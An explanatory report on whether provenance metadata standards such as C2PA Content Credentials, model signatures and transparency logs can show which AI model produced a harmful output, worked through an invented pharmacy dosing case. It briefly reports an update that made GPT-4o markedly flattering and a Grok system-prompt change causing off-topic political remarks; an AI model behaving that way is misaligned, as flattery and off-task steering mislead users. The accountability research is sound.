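# Can provenance metadata standards support accountability for which AI models are deployed?

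## What would an overseer need to know about a deployed model?

Provenance standards are technical rules for attaching signed records to digital files, so that anyone who receives a file can check who vouched for it and whether it has changed since. Engineers developed them for photographs, video and software, and more recently for AI models. They matter for AI governance because people can't tell much about a model from its product name. A company can change the model and keep the name, or sell another developer's model under its own brand. Before a regulator, auditor or court can assign responsibility for what a deployed model did, it must establish which model it was, and signed records are one possible source of evidence.

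### The investigator's case

The sections that follow all use one invented case. A company sells a drug-information assistant to pharmacies under its own product name. To make the assistant, the company downloaded an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the learned numbers for anyone to use), trained it further on pharmacy questions, and compressed the result to run on cheaper hardware. The assistant answers a question about a child's dose with a figure that is ten times too high. A pharmacist relies on the answer, and the child falls seriously ill. An investigator asks the company which model produced it.

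The product name does not settle the matter. The investigator needs five separate facts:

- identity: which exact weights and settings the company has;
- lineage: which earlier models, data and processing steps those weights came from;
- the running model: which weights the service had loaded at the time;
- the output: which model produced this particular answer;
- coverage: whether the company's records list every place where it has deployed a model.

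If information about identity, lineage, the running model or the output is missing, an overseer cannot trace a harmful answer to whoever is responsible for it. Coverage also matters because an unlisted deployment may have produced the answer, and services that nobody has complained about yet may have the same fault.

A close commercial parallel involved no such harm. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the origin came out only after Kimi employees examined the model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. In neither account did a provenance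 record reveal the origin. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss", and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name the base model and describe the further training.

Cursor trained Composer 2 substantially beyond its Kimi K2.5 base. A Cursor executive told the press that only about a quarter of the computing work behind Composer 2 went into the base, and on Cursor's own benchmark Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. An overseer therefore could not assume that test results for the base model described the product. VentureBeat pointed out that any business building specialised applications on open models faces the same choice of base as Cursor.

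### Identity and lineage

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine the model's output for a given input. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that there are often billions of them and that they do nothing until separate software carries out the calculations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface.

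A deployed model's identity includes its settings as well as its weights. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give two examples from 2025. In April, OpenAI released an update under the same product name that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering. In May, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of its Grok chatbot (the developer's standing instructions, placed ahead of every user's question), and Grok began raising a South African political topic in unrelated conversations. Changing a system prompt doesn't alter the weights, so an investigator who had only the weights would have missed the cause of Grok's behavior.

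Some products change much faster than that. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' reactions to Composer, adjusts all the weights in response, tests the result and deploys it, as often as every five hours. Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, so two customers could have been using different weights at the same time. Cursor's later announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, names Kimi K2.5 as the base from the start. Cursor also offers a faster default variant "with the same intelligence", which leaves open whether the two variants run identical weights.

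Lineage is harder to pin down than identity because there are several ways to make one model from another, and they leave different traces.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) notes that this typically takes only hundreds to thousands of examples and yields a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, which the operator loads and serves separately from the original. The report also calls the line between initial training and fine-tuning a matter of choice, so two honest companies could describe the same training history differently.

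Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, so that 0.7312 might become 0.75. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about half a terabyte at four. The compressed model behaves much like the original but not identically, and its file is different throughout. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) groups quantised weights with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a base model. A company that uses an adapter may leave the base file unchanged. The deployed model then consists of two files, and a record of only one would be misleading.

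Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student does not copy the teacher's weights, so their weight files may have nothing in common even though much of the student's behaviour comes from the teacher.

Outsiders often cannot see any of these files. Many developers keep their weights private and offer access through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules and protocols that lets AI systems and other software communicate (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). A customer's software sends in a question and gets back an answer. The pharmacies in the case have only that answer and the product name, while the company holds all the other information.

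### The running model, the output and coverage

If the company hands the investigator a folder of weights, nothing in it shows that the servers had loaded those weights on the day in question. The company may have been serving a cheaper model than the one it named (model substitution), or an update may have reached only half of its servers. Intent affects liability, but in both cases the investigator needs evidence of which weights the servers had loaded.

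In their research on incident investigation, Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report include the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group incidents that share a cause and reconstruct what happened. They recommend that reports also include runtime details such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. They also want developers to keep a change log for each version, covering new training data, learning methods and changes to the surrounding code.

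Tracing an answer to a specific model requires even more detailed records. A single service may use several models, such as one to write the answer and another to check it, so Ezell and colleagues recommend logs that identify each model or component. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored unless the law required it. If the child's parents complained after two months, a company with a similar policy might already have deleted the log.

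*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) turns similar needs into guidelines and a reporting template. The guidelines call for model version identifiers, a time-stamped history of updates and fine-tuning, and storage that makes unauthorised changes detectable. The template is less detailed. It requires a model name and version, but its section on the implicated system has no field for a base model or a fingerprint of the weights. This is a weakness because the company chooses the version number. It could label two different sets of weights "version 2.1", carelessly or deliberately, and a completed form would not reveal it.

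Even a perfect log of one service doesn't show where else the model is deployed. The company may have licensed the same weights to a hospital chain, or left an old version running for a single customer. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident can be scattered across cloud providers, downstream developers and the applications that use a model's outputs, with no one party able to see them all. They list counting the harm one model causes across many separate deployments as an unsolved problem. Doing so would require a list of those deployments.

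### Hashes, signatures and logs

Version labels are unreliable because people choose them. A hash, by contrast, is a fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. The widely used method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. For a text file containing only the word "hello", the hash begins 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalized, the hash begins 185f8db3, and the rest of it changes too. In practice no one can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash is a good way to identify a file.

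Hashes are a poor way to establish lineage. Comparing them shows whether two files are identical, but not how much they differ. Once a company has fine-tuned and quantised an open-weight model, the result's hash bears no resemblance to the original's, even though one model came directly from the other. Someone has to state the connection, or an investigator has to find it by other means.

A digital signature links such a statement to a responsible party. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce a short value, which anyone with the public key can check against the file. The check fails if even one character of the file changes afterwards.

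However, a public key is only a long number and does not by itself identify its owner. A certificate is a signed statement from an organisation, called a certificate authority, that a given key belongs to a given company. A more senior authority may vouch for the certificate authority, and this chain of trust ends at a list of authorities that the checking software already accepts. Web browsers use the same system to confirm that they have reached the right website.

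An attestation is a signed statement that a file or a running system has some property, for example that a particular server has loaded weights with a particular hash. Unlike a signature on a stored file, an attestation could in principle cover the model that is running. Its reliability depends on who controls the signing key and how the signer learned the fact. If a company issues attestations about its own servers, an overseer still has to trust the company.

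A transparency log is a public, append-only list of signing events. If its operator deletes or rewrites an entry, people who kept evidence of the earlier list can detect the change. Google recommends such a log for AI models, arguing that it lets anyone audit what a signer has signed and stops a publisher from secretly giving different users different files.

Two families of standards use these tools, one for media files and one for software and models. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media companies formed in 2021, publishes the standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of where an image, video or other file came from and how it was edited. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British partners, compares them to nutrition labels on food because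 they are meant to help audiences judge what they are looking at. For software and models, developers sign the files that make up a model and list its components in a bill of materials. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released signing software for models so that users could verify that the model in an application is exactly the one its developers made.

Content Credentials trace an output back to its origin, and model signatures track stored weights to the next user. Neither quite serves the investigator's purpose, because neither covers the service in between, where a company loads a set of weights and uses them to answer a question.

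### Tamper-evident, true and complete

A valid signature makes a record tamper-evident, which means that any later change to it can be detected. It does not ensure that the record is true (its statements are correct) or complete (it leaves out nothing that matters). These three properties are easy to confuse, so a valid signature can give people too much confidence in a record.

In the pharmacy case, the company might sign a record that names the wrong base model, because an engineer made a mistake or because the real one had an awkward licence, and the signature would still verify. It would also verify if the record named the right base model but left out a second round of fine-tuning. Every statement in that record would be true, but the investigator would miss the step that introduced the fault. Cursor's launch announcement had a similar omission, which a signature would not have revealed.

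C2PA (2025) explains that a valid Content Credential shows that a record is well formed, free from tampering and signed by a party on a known trust list, but not that its contents are "true". C2PA also accepts that provenance "is not always complete". NSA and its partners add that the system is generally opt-in, and that creators decide how much to include and may have legitimate reasons, such as privacy, to include nothing. That is sensible for photographs, but it means that a missing entry proves very little to an overseer unless some rule required the company to make one.

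Tamper-evidence does not stop the holder of the signing key from replacing the record. The company could write a new record the morning after the child fell ill, sign it, and present it as the original. Trusted timestamps guard against this. As C2PA describes them, an outside authority confirms that the exact file and record existed at a given moment. An entry in a transparency log can serve a similar purpose. A company that signed and time-stamped its record before the accident can no longer swap it for a more convenient one. If the investigator then shows from other evidence that the record was false, the signature ties the false statement to the company's own key.

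## What do Content Credentials record about the AI model behind a file?

Suppose the drug-information assistant can also present an answer as an illustrated dosing chart, and the pharmacist saved one with the same tenfold error as a JPEG. If the company uses Content Credentials, the file contains a signed record of its origin, which the investigator can read without the company's help. That record can name the company, the product and a model. However, C2PA's disclosure statement for AI models has no dedicated field for a hash of the weights, so a typical record would not show which weights produced the chart.

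### Building a manifest

The record takes the form of a manifest, a signed bundle of statements about one file. Under version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, dated January 2026, every manifest has three parts:

- assertions, which are labelled statements about the file, such as what software created it and when;
- a claim, which lists the assertions and gives a hash of each one;
- a claim signature, which is a digital signature on the claim.

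C2PA calls the software that assembles these parts the claim generator. For the dosing chart, it would be the part of the company's service that saves the image. It writes the assertions, computes a hash of the image data, and stores that hash as another assertion, called the hard binding. It then builds the claim, signs it with a private key, and embeds the manifest in the JPEG.

The signature protects the assertions indirectly, because the software signs a claim that contains a hash of each one. If someone later changed an assertion from "version 2.1" to "version 2.2", its hash would no longer match the one in the claim. If they also replaced the hash in the claim, the signature would no longer be valid.

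The manifest includes a hash of the image file, and embedding the manifest would change that hash. The claim generator therefore leaves out the bytes that the manifest occupies when it calculates the hash. In one of C2PA's examples, the software skips 4,213 bytes, starting at byte 9,960, and hashes everything else. If a format has no room for a manifest, the company can keep it in a separate file. Websites often strip embedded manifests from images, which can leave an investigator without a manifest to examine.

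When someone edits or reuses a file, the software adds a new manifest and leaves the old one unchanged. Suppose the pharmacy places the chart in a PDF leaflet for patients. The leaflet software writes a manifest for the PDF, lists the chart as an "ingredient", and should copy the chart's manifest into the PDF. The ingredient's label shows how it relates to the new file: parentOf for the file that someone edited, componentOf for an item placed inside the new file, and inputTo for something fed into a process such as an AI model. An investigator who has only the leaflet can therefore trace it back to the chart and the chart's signer.

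Software that handles the file later cannot alter an earlier assertion, but it can redact certain kinds of assertion, which it must list in its own claim. The investigator would see that an assertion had been removed but could not read it.

All of this is file lineage, which connects the leaflet to the chart. It does not show that the company made the model that generated the chart from an open-weight model.

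### The signer's identity

The certificate that accompanies the claim signature identifies the signer. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, which defines a readable text version of a manifest, has fields for the certificate's subject (the signer), issuer and validity period.

The signer is usually a company. According to the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), it is the vendor whose software or hardware made the claim. Since version 2.0 (January 2024), C2PA's default list of trusted certificates has focused on hardware and software, and the standard no longer includes the features that identified people. The working group's identity assertion is a separate extension that lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the file.

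If the company's own service signs the dosing chart, the certificate would name the company. If the company rents an image generator that signs its output, the certificate might name the generator's provider. Either way, the signature identifies an organisation responsible for the signing software, and any information about the model has to come from the assertions.

### Trust lists and conformance

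Anyone can create a key and a certificate with any name on it, so checking software also has to decide whether to trust the certificate. C2PA calls a manifest well-formed if it follows the format's rules, and valid if it also has a correct signature from a certificate that was in date and that the issuer had not revoked. A trusted manifest meets both conditions, and its certificate also leads back to an authority on the checker's trust list. In a sample report in C2PA's crJSON document, the signature and the image hash both pass, but the certificate fails as untrusted.

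The C2PA Trust List contains the certificate authorities that C2PA accepts for hardware and software that sign claims. An entry can have start and end dates, so removing an authority does not automatically make all its earlier signatures untrusted. Since version 2.2, released in May 2025, the list has applied only to certificates marked specifically for signing C2PA claims. Users of checking software can add other authorities. A medicines regulator could use that option to accept only certificates from an authority that had verified suppliers of pharmacy software.

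Version 2.3 also lets a claim generator record which trust list it used to check an ingredient, and which version of that list. An auditor who examines the leaflet years later could then see why the pharmacy's software accepted the chart.

C2PA sets requirements for the file format and for the tools that create and verify credentials, but leaves the implementation to companies. Because a specification does not ensure that products follow it, C2PA also runs a conformance programme for products. The programme's assurance levels reflect how well a product protects its signing key and the software that writes the record.

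A high level would make it less likely that an outsider had signed the chart in the company's name, assuming C2PA's checks are sound, which security researchers dispute. It would give no assurance about the model, because an AI product can conform fully to C2PA's requirements without naming the model it used.

### The fields that describe AI

C2PA added its main field for AI models in version 2.4 of its specification, released in April 2026. That July it published a guide for developers, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026). The guide is advisory, and the specification takes precedence over it. For a new AI-generated file, the guide describes a "created" action that contains the time, a digitalSourceType and a softwareAgent.

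The digitalSourceType is a code from a list kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media. The code trainedAlgorithmicMedia means that a trained model made the whole file without directly using existing media as its main input. Other codes cover existing media altered with generative AI, composites with at least one AI-generated element, and human edits. These codes distinguish a photograph from a generated image, but they don't identify the model, because every image generator uses the same code.

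The softwareAgent field records the name and, optionally, the version of the tool that carried out the action. The vendor chooses both. C2PA's example is "Fabrikam Text2Image", version 3.5, from a fictional company. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group, publishes free software for writing credentials. Its *Writing assertions and actions* gives "This image was generated using Adobe Firefly" as an example of a statement that a vendor might sign. Adobe has released several image models under the Firefly name, so a credential with only that statement would identify the product line but not the model.

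Version 2.4 adds an assertion called c2pa.ai-disclosure. C2PA describes its purpose as "full disclosure of the AI model(s) used", but only modelType is mandatory. modelName and modelIdentifier are optional, although C2PA advises developers to fill them in where they have the information. The assertion can also include the scientific field of the content and the degree of human oversight.

The mandatory field is the least informative of the three. In one of C2PA's examples, it refers to Hugging Face's Transformers, a software library used to run many different models. Other standard types, which C2PA listed in version 2.2, include PyTorch, TensorFlow and ONNX models. These names refer to software frameworks or file formats, so they don't identify the particular model that made a file. In another example in the 2026 guide, the same field contains "diffusion", a general technique for generating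 images. Two companies could therefore fill in the required field with different kinds of information.

Google (2026) has published code that implements the version 2.4 schema and lists every field in the assertion, none of which is for a hash of the weights. The closest field is modelIdentifier, which holds a unique identifier such as a web address. A company could put a hash in the open metadata field, but checking software would not look for it there, and two companies might record it in different ways.

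In C2PA's examples, the hash next to the disclosure is a hash of the disclosure statement, not of the model. It prevents someone from swapping the statement for another, but it would stay the same even if the model changed completely.

A company can also edit the page at the web address after signing the image. C2PA has a format for outside links that includes a hash of the linked data, which makes later changes detectable, but modelIdentifier holds only text.

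### A manifest for the dosing chart

The table shows what the chart's manifest might contain if the company filled in the optional model fields. DoseChart is an invented product name.

| Field | Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate subject | The company's legal name | The company's key signed the record | Whether the company made the model |
| Hard binding | A SHA-256 hash | The image data has not changed since signing | Whether the dose is correct |
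| Time of creation | 3 June 2026, 10:14 | The time that the company gave | Whether its clock was right |
| digitalSourceType | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | The company declared the image to be AI-generated | Which model generated it |
| softwareAgent | DoseChart 2.1 | The product and version that the company named | Which weights "2.1" meant that morning |
| modelType | PyTorch model | The kind of model that the company declared | Which of many such models it was |
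| modelName | DoseChart 2.1 | The company's name for the model | The base model, fine-tuning and quantisation |
| modelIdentifier | A page on the company's website | Where the company describes the model | Whether the page has changed since |
| Human oversight | human_validated | The company declared that a person had checked the output | Who checked it, and how |

The product and the model have the same name here, as in one of C2PA's examples, where the software is "Fabrikam AI", version 2.0, and the model is "Fabrikam AI 2.0". A company that follows this pattern fills in an extra field without adding information.

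The service might also use two models, with a language model working out the dose and an image model drawing the chart around it. The error would then have come from the language model, but the company would most naturally list the image model because the file is an image. A manifest can contain several assertions of the same type, so the company could disclose both models. If it disclosed only one, the investigator would have no sign that the other existed.

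Despite these gaps, the manifest can point to better evidence. The investigator could ask the company which weights its servers had loaded as DoseChart 2.1 at 10:14 on 3 June. If the company had used a new identifier for every deployment and kept a log matching each identifier to a hash, the investigator could use the identifier in the chart's manifest to find the exact log entry.

A setting in the signing software affects how firmly the company has committed itself to these statements. C2PA attributes "created" assertions to the signer, but not "gathered" ones, which the claim generator received from elsewhere. The Content Authenticity Initiative's software treats everything except the hard binding as gathered unless the developer changes the setting. Its sample configuration marks actions, thumbnails and ingredients as created, but not the AI disclosure. If the company copied that sample,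 it would have vouched for softwareAgent but not for modelName. It could then argue in court that it had never asserted which model drew the chart, even though its signature covers the model's name.

### Prompts, settings and other companies' models

A manifest can also record the inputs to the model, such as the text prompt, reference images and numerical settings. C2PA calls these inputs the generation recipe and stores each one as an inputTo ingredient. One example lists a random seed of 2847391052, 50 processing steps and a guidance scale of 7.5, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt.

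These details would help the investigator test a suspicion. The company might be able to regenerate the chart with the same weights, prompt, seed and software, and a clear mismatch would suggest that something in the record was wrong. But including them is optional, and C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data. The pharmacist's prompt could include the child's age, weight and medicines, which anyone who received the chart would also receive. The company therefore has a good reason to keep the prompt in its own logs rather than in the file.

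Content Credentials record less about the model when a company uses another company's model. If an outside image service returns a picture without a manifest, C2PA lets the company list that picture as an ingredient and declare it AI-generated. Checking software then reports the ingredient's provenance as unknown and does not treat the missing provenance as a failure. The company can attach a model disclosure to the ingredient, but it would be repeating whatever the image service had told it.

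Information can also be lost when the outside service does supply a manifest. C2PA's guide describes how software might prune or summarise part of a file's history and keep only the key AI labels. The final file could then be correctly marked as AI-generated without naming the model.

### Credentials for models and datasets

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which accompanies version 1.4 of the specification (November 2023), also describes a way to attach credentials to models. The guidance is mainly meant to defend against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model, its training data or its software to cause wrong predictions. The credentials would also be useful to an overseer because they include a hash of the weights.

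The guidance uses the example of a model that finds brain tumours in scans. An asset type assertion gives the kind of model, here OpenVINO, an Intel software format. The model consists of two files, one for its structure and one for its weights, and the manifest lists each as an ingredient with a web address and a SHA-256 hash. The manifest lists the training dataset in the same way, as a third ingredient. For a large dataset, a single assertion can list the hashes of many files.

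An image's manifest could then include the model as an ingredient. For the dosing chart, the investigator would go from the image to the model's credential and read the hash of the weights and possibly of the training data. If the company handed over a folder of weights, the investigator could compare its hash with the one in the credential. This would fill the largest gap in the table above. In principle, the company could also list its open-weight base model as an ingredient of its own model, although the guidance has no example of a fine-tuned or quantised model.

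Even this fuller chain would not reveal model substitution. The model's credential can show that a set of weights is unchanged, but only the company's statement links the chart to those weights.

The guidance includes an attestation assertion that covers the software and characteristics of the devices on which a developer created the model. This could help to show that training took place on a particular machine, but the investigator needs the equivalent for the server that answered the pharmacist. The guidance suggests adding information about the environment in which a model ran to the credential of its output, but it does not set out a format for doing so. In August 2024, C2PA (2024) was still presenting attestation as a proposal and asking implementers for feedback, and version 2.3 does not include it among the standard assertions.

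Parts of the guidance are outdated because the specification has since changed. The guidance relies on an assertion about data mining and AI training that C2PA removed from the core specification in version 2.0. One of its examples uses SHA-1, an older hash method that version 2.3 does not allow. Other parts are still current, including the asset types and the assertion for listing many files. In the version 2.4 code from Google, the asset type contains only a type and a version, not a hash, so the hash has to come from an ingredient or a hard binding.

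C2PA's 2026 guide instead describes the model in the text fields of the AI disclosure and uses ingredients for prompts, reference images, settings and training data. Its examples do not list the model's weights as an ingredient. This approach is easier for developers to follow than the older one, but it gives investigators the model's name instead of a hash.

The 2023 guidance offers little evidence of use. Its public example is a demonstration dataset from the company Metaphysic, with one file in each of its three parts. The guidance names no AI provider that distributes models with Content Credentials. In its brain-tumour example, the structure file, the weights and the training data all have the same placeholder hash. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports that more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates support the standard as a whole, but that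 support is for labelling media.

### Plain text and other outputs

Content Credentials work least well for text, and the answer that misled the pharmacist was a line of text. Image, audio and video files, PDFs and common office documents all have places to store extra data that viewers never see. In a PDF, a manifest can even specify which paragraphs AI wrote. A plain text message contains only its characters, so it has no separate place for this data.

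In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA added a method for embedding a manifest in plain text. The software converts the manifest into invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors and places them in the text. The hard binding works as it does for an image, with a hash that leaves out the hidden characters.

A manifest embedded in text can be much larger than the text itself. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, and each takes up three or four bytes in UTF-8. At that rate, the 4,213-byte manifest from C2PA's example would grow to between about 13,000 and 17,000 bytes, while the assistant's answer about the child's dose might be 80 bytes long.

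People also treat text differently from images. A pharmacist may copy one sentence out of a long answer, which will no longer match a hash of the whole answer, or retype the figure into a patient's record, which leaves out any hidden characters. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, but software can hash the answer only when it is complete, so the credential would arrive after the pharmacist had begun reading. The company could store manifests separately, but it would then need a reliable way to match each one to its answer.

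Some AI outputs are never shared as files. A model might rank patients by risk, reject an insurance claim or place an order with a supplier, and the result may be a single entry in a database. C2PA has a source type for AI-generated data that is not media, so a company could save such a result in a file and sign it. But the database would work without that file, so the company would have to create and keep it purely as evidence.

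## Do Content Credentials survive publication and sharing?

Social networks routinely alter the images people upload, and few preserve Content Credentials when they do. The pharmacist who saved the dosing chart straight from the assistant has a JPEG with its manifest intact. But if the pharmacist also posted the chart to a professional group on a social network, and staff at a second pharmacy relied on the posted copy, an investigator who downloads that copy will probably find no manifest, even if nobody has tampered with the file.

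### How uploading removes a credential

A social network rarely shows the exact file a user uploaded. Its software decodes the image into pixels, shrinks it to fit a phone screen, compresses it again and saves the result as a new file. If the software copies only the pixels, the new file lacks the manifest and the rest of the metadata (descriptive data stored with the picture, such as the camera model or location).

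Even if the manifest were copied across, its hard binding would no longer match once the chart had shrunk from 2,400 pixels wide to 1,080. Checking software would report a mismatch, just as it would if someone had changed the dose. In its guidance for implementers, C2PA says that metadata is commonly lost or corrupted on social media, even when the shared image looks identical to the original.

A platform that supports the standard can avoid both problems by signing a new manifest for the smaller image and listing the original as an ingredient, as with the leaflet.

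In its *Security Considerations*, C2PA acknowledges that the standard "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of manifests. C2PA expects checking software to detect when a single assertion is missing, but a file that has lost its whole manifest looks the same as a file that never had one. The investigator therefore could not tell whether someone removed the chart's manifest to hide its origin or the social network removed it by default.

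### What the field tests found

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports a test of whether platforms keep Content Credentials. The newspaper generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file had a Content Credential with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". It then posted the video to eight platforms with the default settings. None of them kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers, in a description they had to click to open. The wording, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI or Sora.

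All eight platforms lost the clip's credentials, which suggests that this was normal practice, although a test with one clip cannot show how often each platform loses them. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the largest platforms, all sit on C2PA's steering committee, so unfamiliarity with the standard does not explain the losses.

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, first audited how often platforms label AI-generated posts. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

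The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. The results depended on how the content was made and which device uploaded it. IPTC, the press standards body that maintains the digitalSourceType codes, inferred from the results which metadata each platform seemed to read. Google and OpenAI put the code inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI puts it in an ordinary photo metadata field.

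| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform appeared to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifests, but not the ordinary field |
| Pinterest | 67% | The ordinary field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's manifests, but not the ordinary field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the ordinary field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | The ordinary field, but not C2PA manifests |

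Pinterest missed Google's images because Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification, and Google's manifests are more complex. LinkedIn recognised everything from two of the three companies and nothing from the third, which fits this explanation well. A platform can therefore treat two companies' content differently even when both follow the standard.

Later evidence is thinner. *Digital Provenance*, a technology review by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms automatically accepted files with C2PA signatures. A platform can accept a signed file without passing its credential on to viewers. *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World* (2026), from the photography site Fstoppers, reports that in April 2026 images on Instagram and X still reached viewers with no verifiable provenance, even if the camera had signed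 them.

IPTC also counts the credentials it finds on websites. On 1 July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reported 15 manifests in 6,845 images, or 0.22%, and four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. Thirteen passed every check, and one had an expired certificate. The last had a valid signature, but the image data had changed after signing. IPTC says the usual cause is re-encoding by a content delivery network, a set of servers that store copies of a website's files closer to its visitors. The count doesn't distinguish images that lost their credentials from images that were never signed, but it does show that an investigator downloading pictures from the web would rarely find credentials.

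### Reading a credential and keeping it

A platform can label a post correctly and still destroy the evidence that an investigator needs. Its software has to read only one code, such as trainedAlgorithmicMedia, to decide whether to show an "AI" label. It can then discard the signer's certificate, the product name, the model name and the time of creation. Staff at the second pharmacy would see that AI had made the dosing chart, but an investigator could not tell which company or model was responsible and would have only the platform's label as evidence that AI was involved.

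If the platform keeps the manifest and lets people download it, the investigator can check the signature independently. The manifest would identify the company and give the name DoseChart 2.1 and the time 10:14 on 3 June, and these details would lead the investigator to the company's deployment log.

Label counts are weak evidence of how many credentials survive. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users saw AI labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook alone over 29 days in October 2024, but a platform could show all of those labels without keeping a single manifest.

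Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without displaying it. A missing label therefore doesn't prove that the platform found no credential. An investigator with legal powers could ask the platform for the original upload or any data it extracted, if it still has them. California has passed a law that requires large platforms to make provenance information available to users.

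### Recovering a lost manifest

The main remedy is to store a second copy of the manifest somewhere else and use the picture itself to find it. C2PA calls the store a manifest repository. The Content Authenticity Initiative uses the term durable Content Credentials for a system that combines the embedded manifest with two ways of finding the stored copy:

- an invisible watermark, which is a pattern of changes to the pixels, too slight to see, that encodes an identifier;
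- a perceptual fingerprint, which is a short code computed from how the picture looks.

A simple perceptual fingerprint shows why this approach can survive resizing. Software shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the others. Resizing the picture barely changes these 64 digits but completely changes its SHA-256 hash. C2PA calls this sort of link a soft binding, in contrast to a hard binding, which depends on the exact data.

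Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* explains how the parts work together, using TrustMark, a free watermarking method from Adobe. For the dosing chart, the process might run like this:

1. The company's service adds a watermark with a unique identifier to the chart and computes a fingerprint of the picture.
2. It includes the fingerprint in the manifest, signs the manifest, embeds one copy in the JPEG and sends another to a repository.
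3. The social network resizes the chart and discards the embedded copy.
4. The investigator's software reads the identifier from the pixels of the downloaded chart and asks the repository for the matching manifest.
5. The software checks the manifest's signature, then compares the downloaded chart with the signed fingerprint.

The last step is necessary because someone could copy the company's watermark onto an unrelated picture. The identifier would then lead to a genuine manifest for a different image, and the fingerprint comparison should expose the mismatch. If the watermark is unreadable, software could search by fingerprint instead. But C2PA notes that a soft binding can associate one manifest with several files, so the investigator would still need to check any match.

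Even after a successful lookup, the investigator could show that the chart came from the company but not whether the model had written the wrong dose or someone had edited it later. The recovered manifest describes the original chart, and its hard binding will not match the resized copy. The fingerprint tolerates small changes by design, so it might match both a version that says "0.5 ml" and one that says "5 ml". A thumbnail in the manifest might settle the question if the dose were legible. Otherwise the investigator would need the original file.

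### How reliable the lookup is

The Content Authenticity Initiative states that TrustMark, unlike metadata, can survive processing by content platforms, but its announcement gives no success rate. It would be useful to know what share of charts still had a readable identifier after a named platform processed them, and how often unrelated images produced a false match.

In one recent case, an invisible watermark remained readable after an image had spread widely. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support that went viral in July 2026. Detection tools eventually identified it as AI-generated with the help of a watermark of the kind some AI generators embed. The investigator would also need the watermark to lead to a record of the model.

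Deliberate evasion is a harder test than ordinary sharing. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that only 20 of the 60 combinations of methods Microsoft modelled gave high confidence, and that these relied on a valid manifest or a watermark leading to one.

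Some AI companies offer a simpler service that checks whether their own tools made a file. In 2025 the Post reported that OpenAI's detector for Sora videos was for internal use only. OpenAI has since released a public verification tool, and OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* now links to it. According to *OpenAI pushes content credentials further into generated media* (2026), OpenAI combines Content Credentials with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google. A tool like this could help if the drug-information company had made its chart with OpenAI's image generator, but it would be little use if the company had used its own adapted open-weight model and had not built a similar tool.

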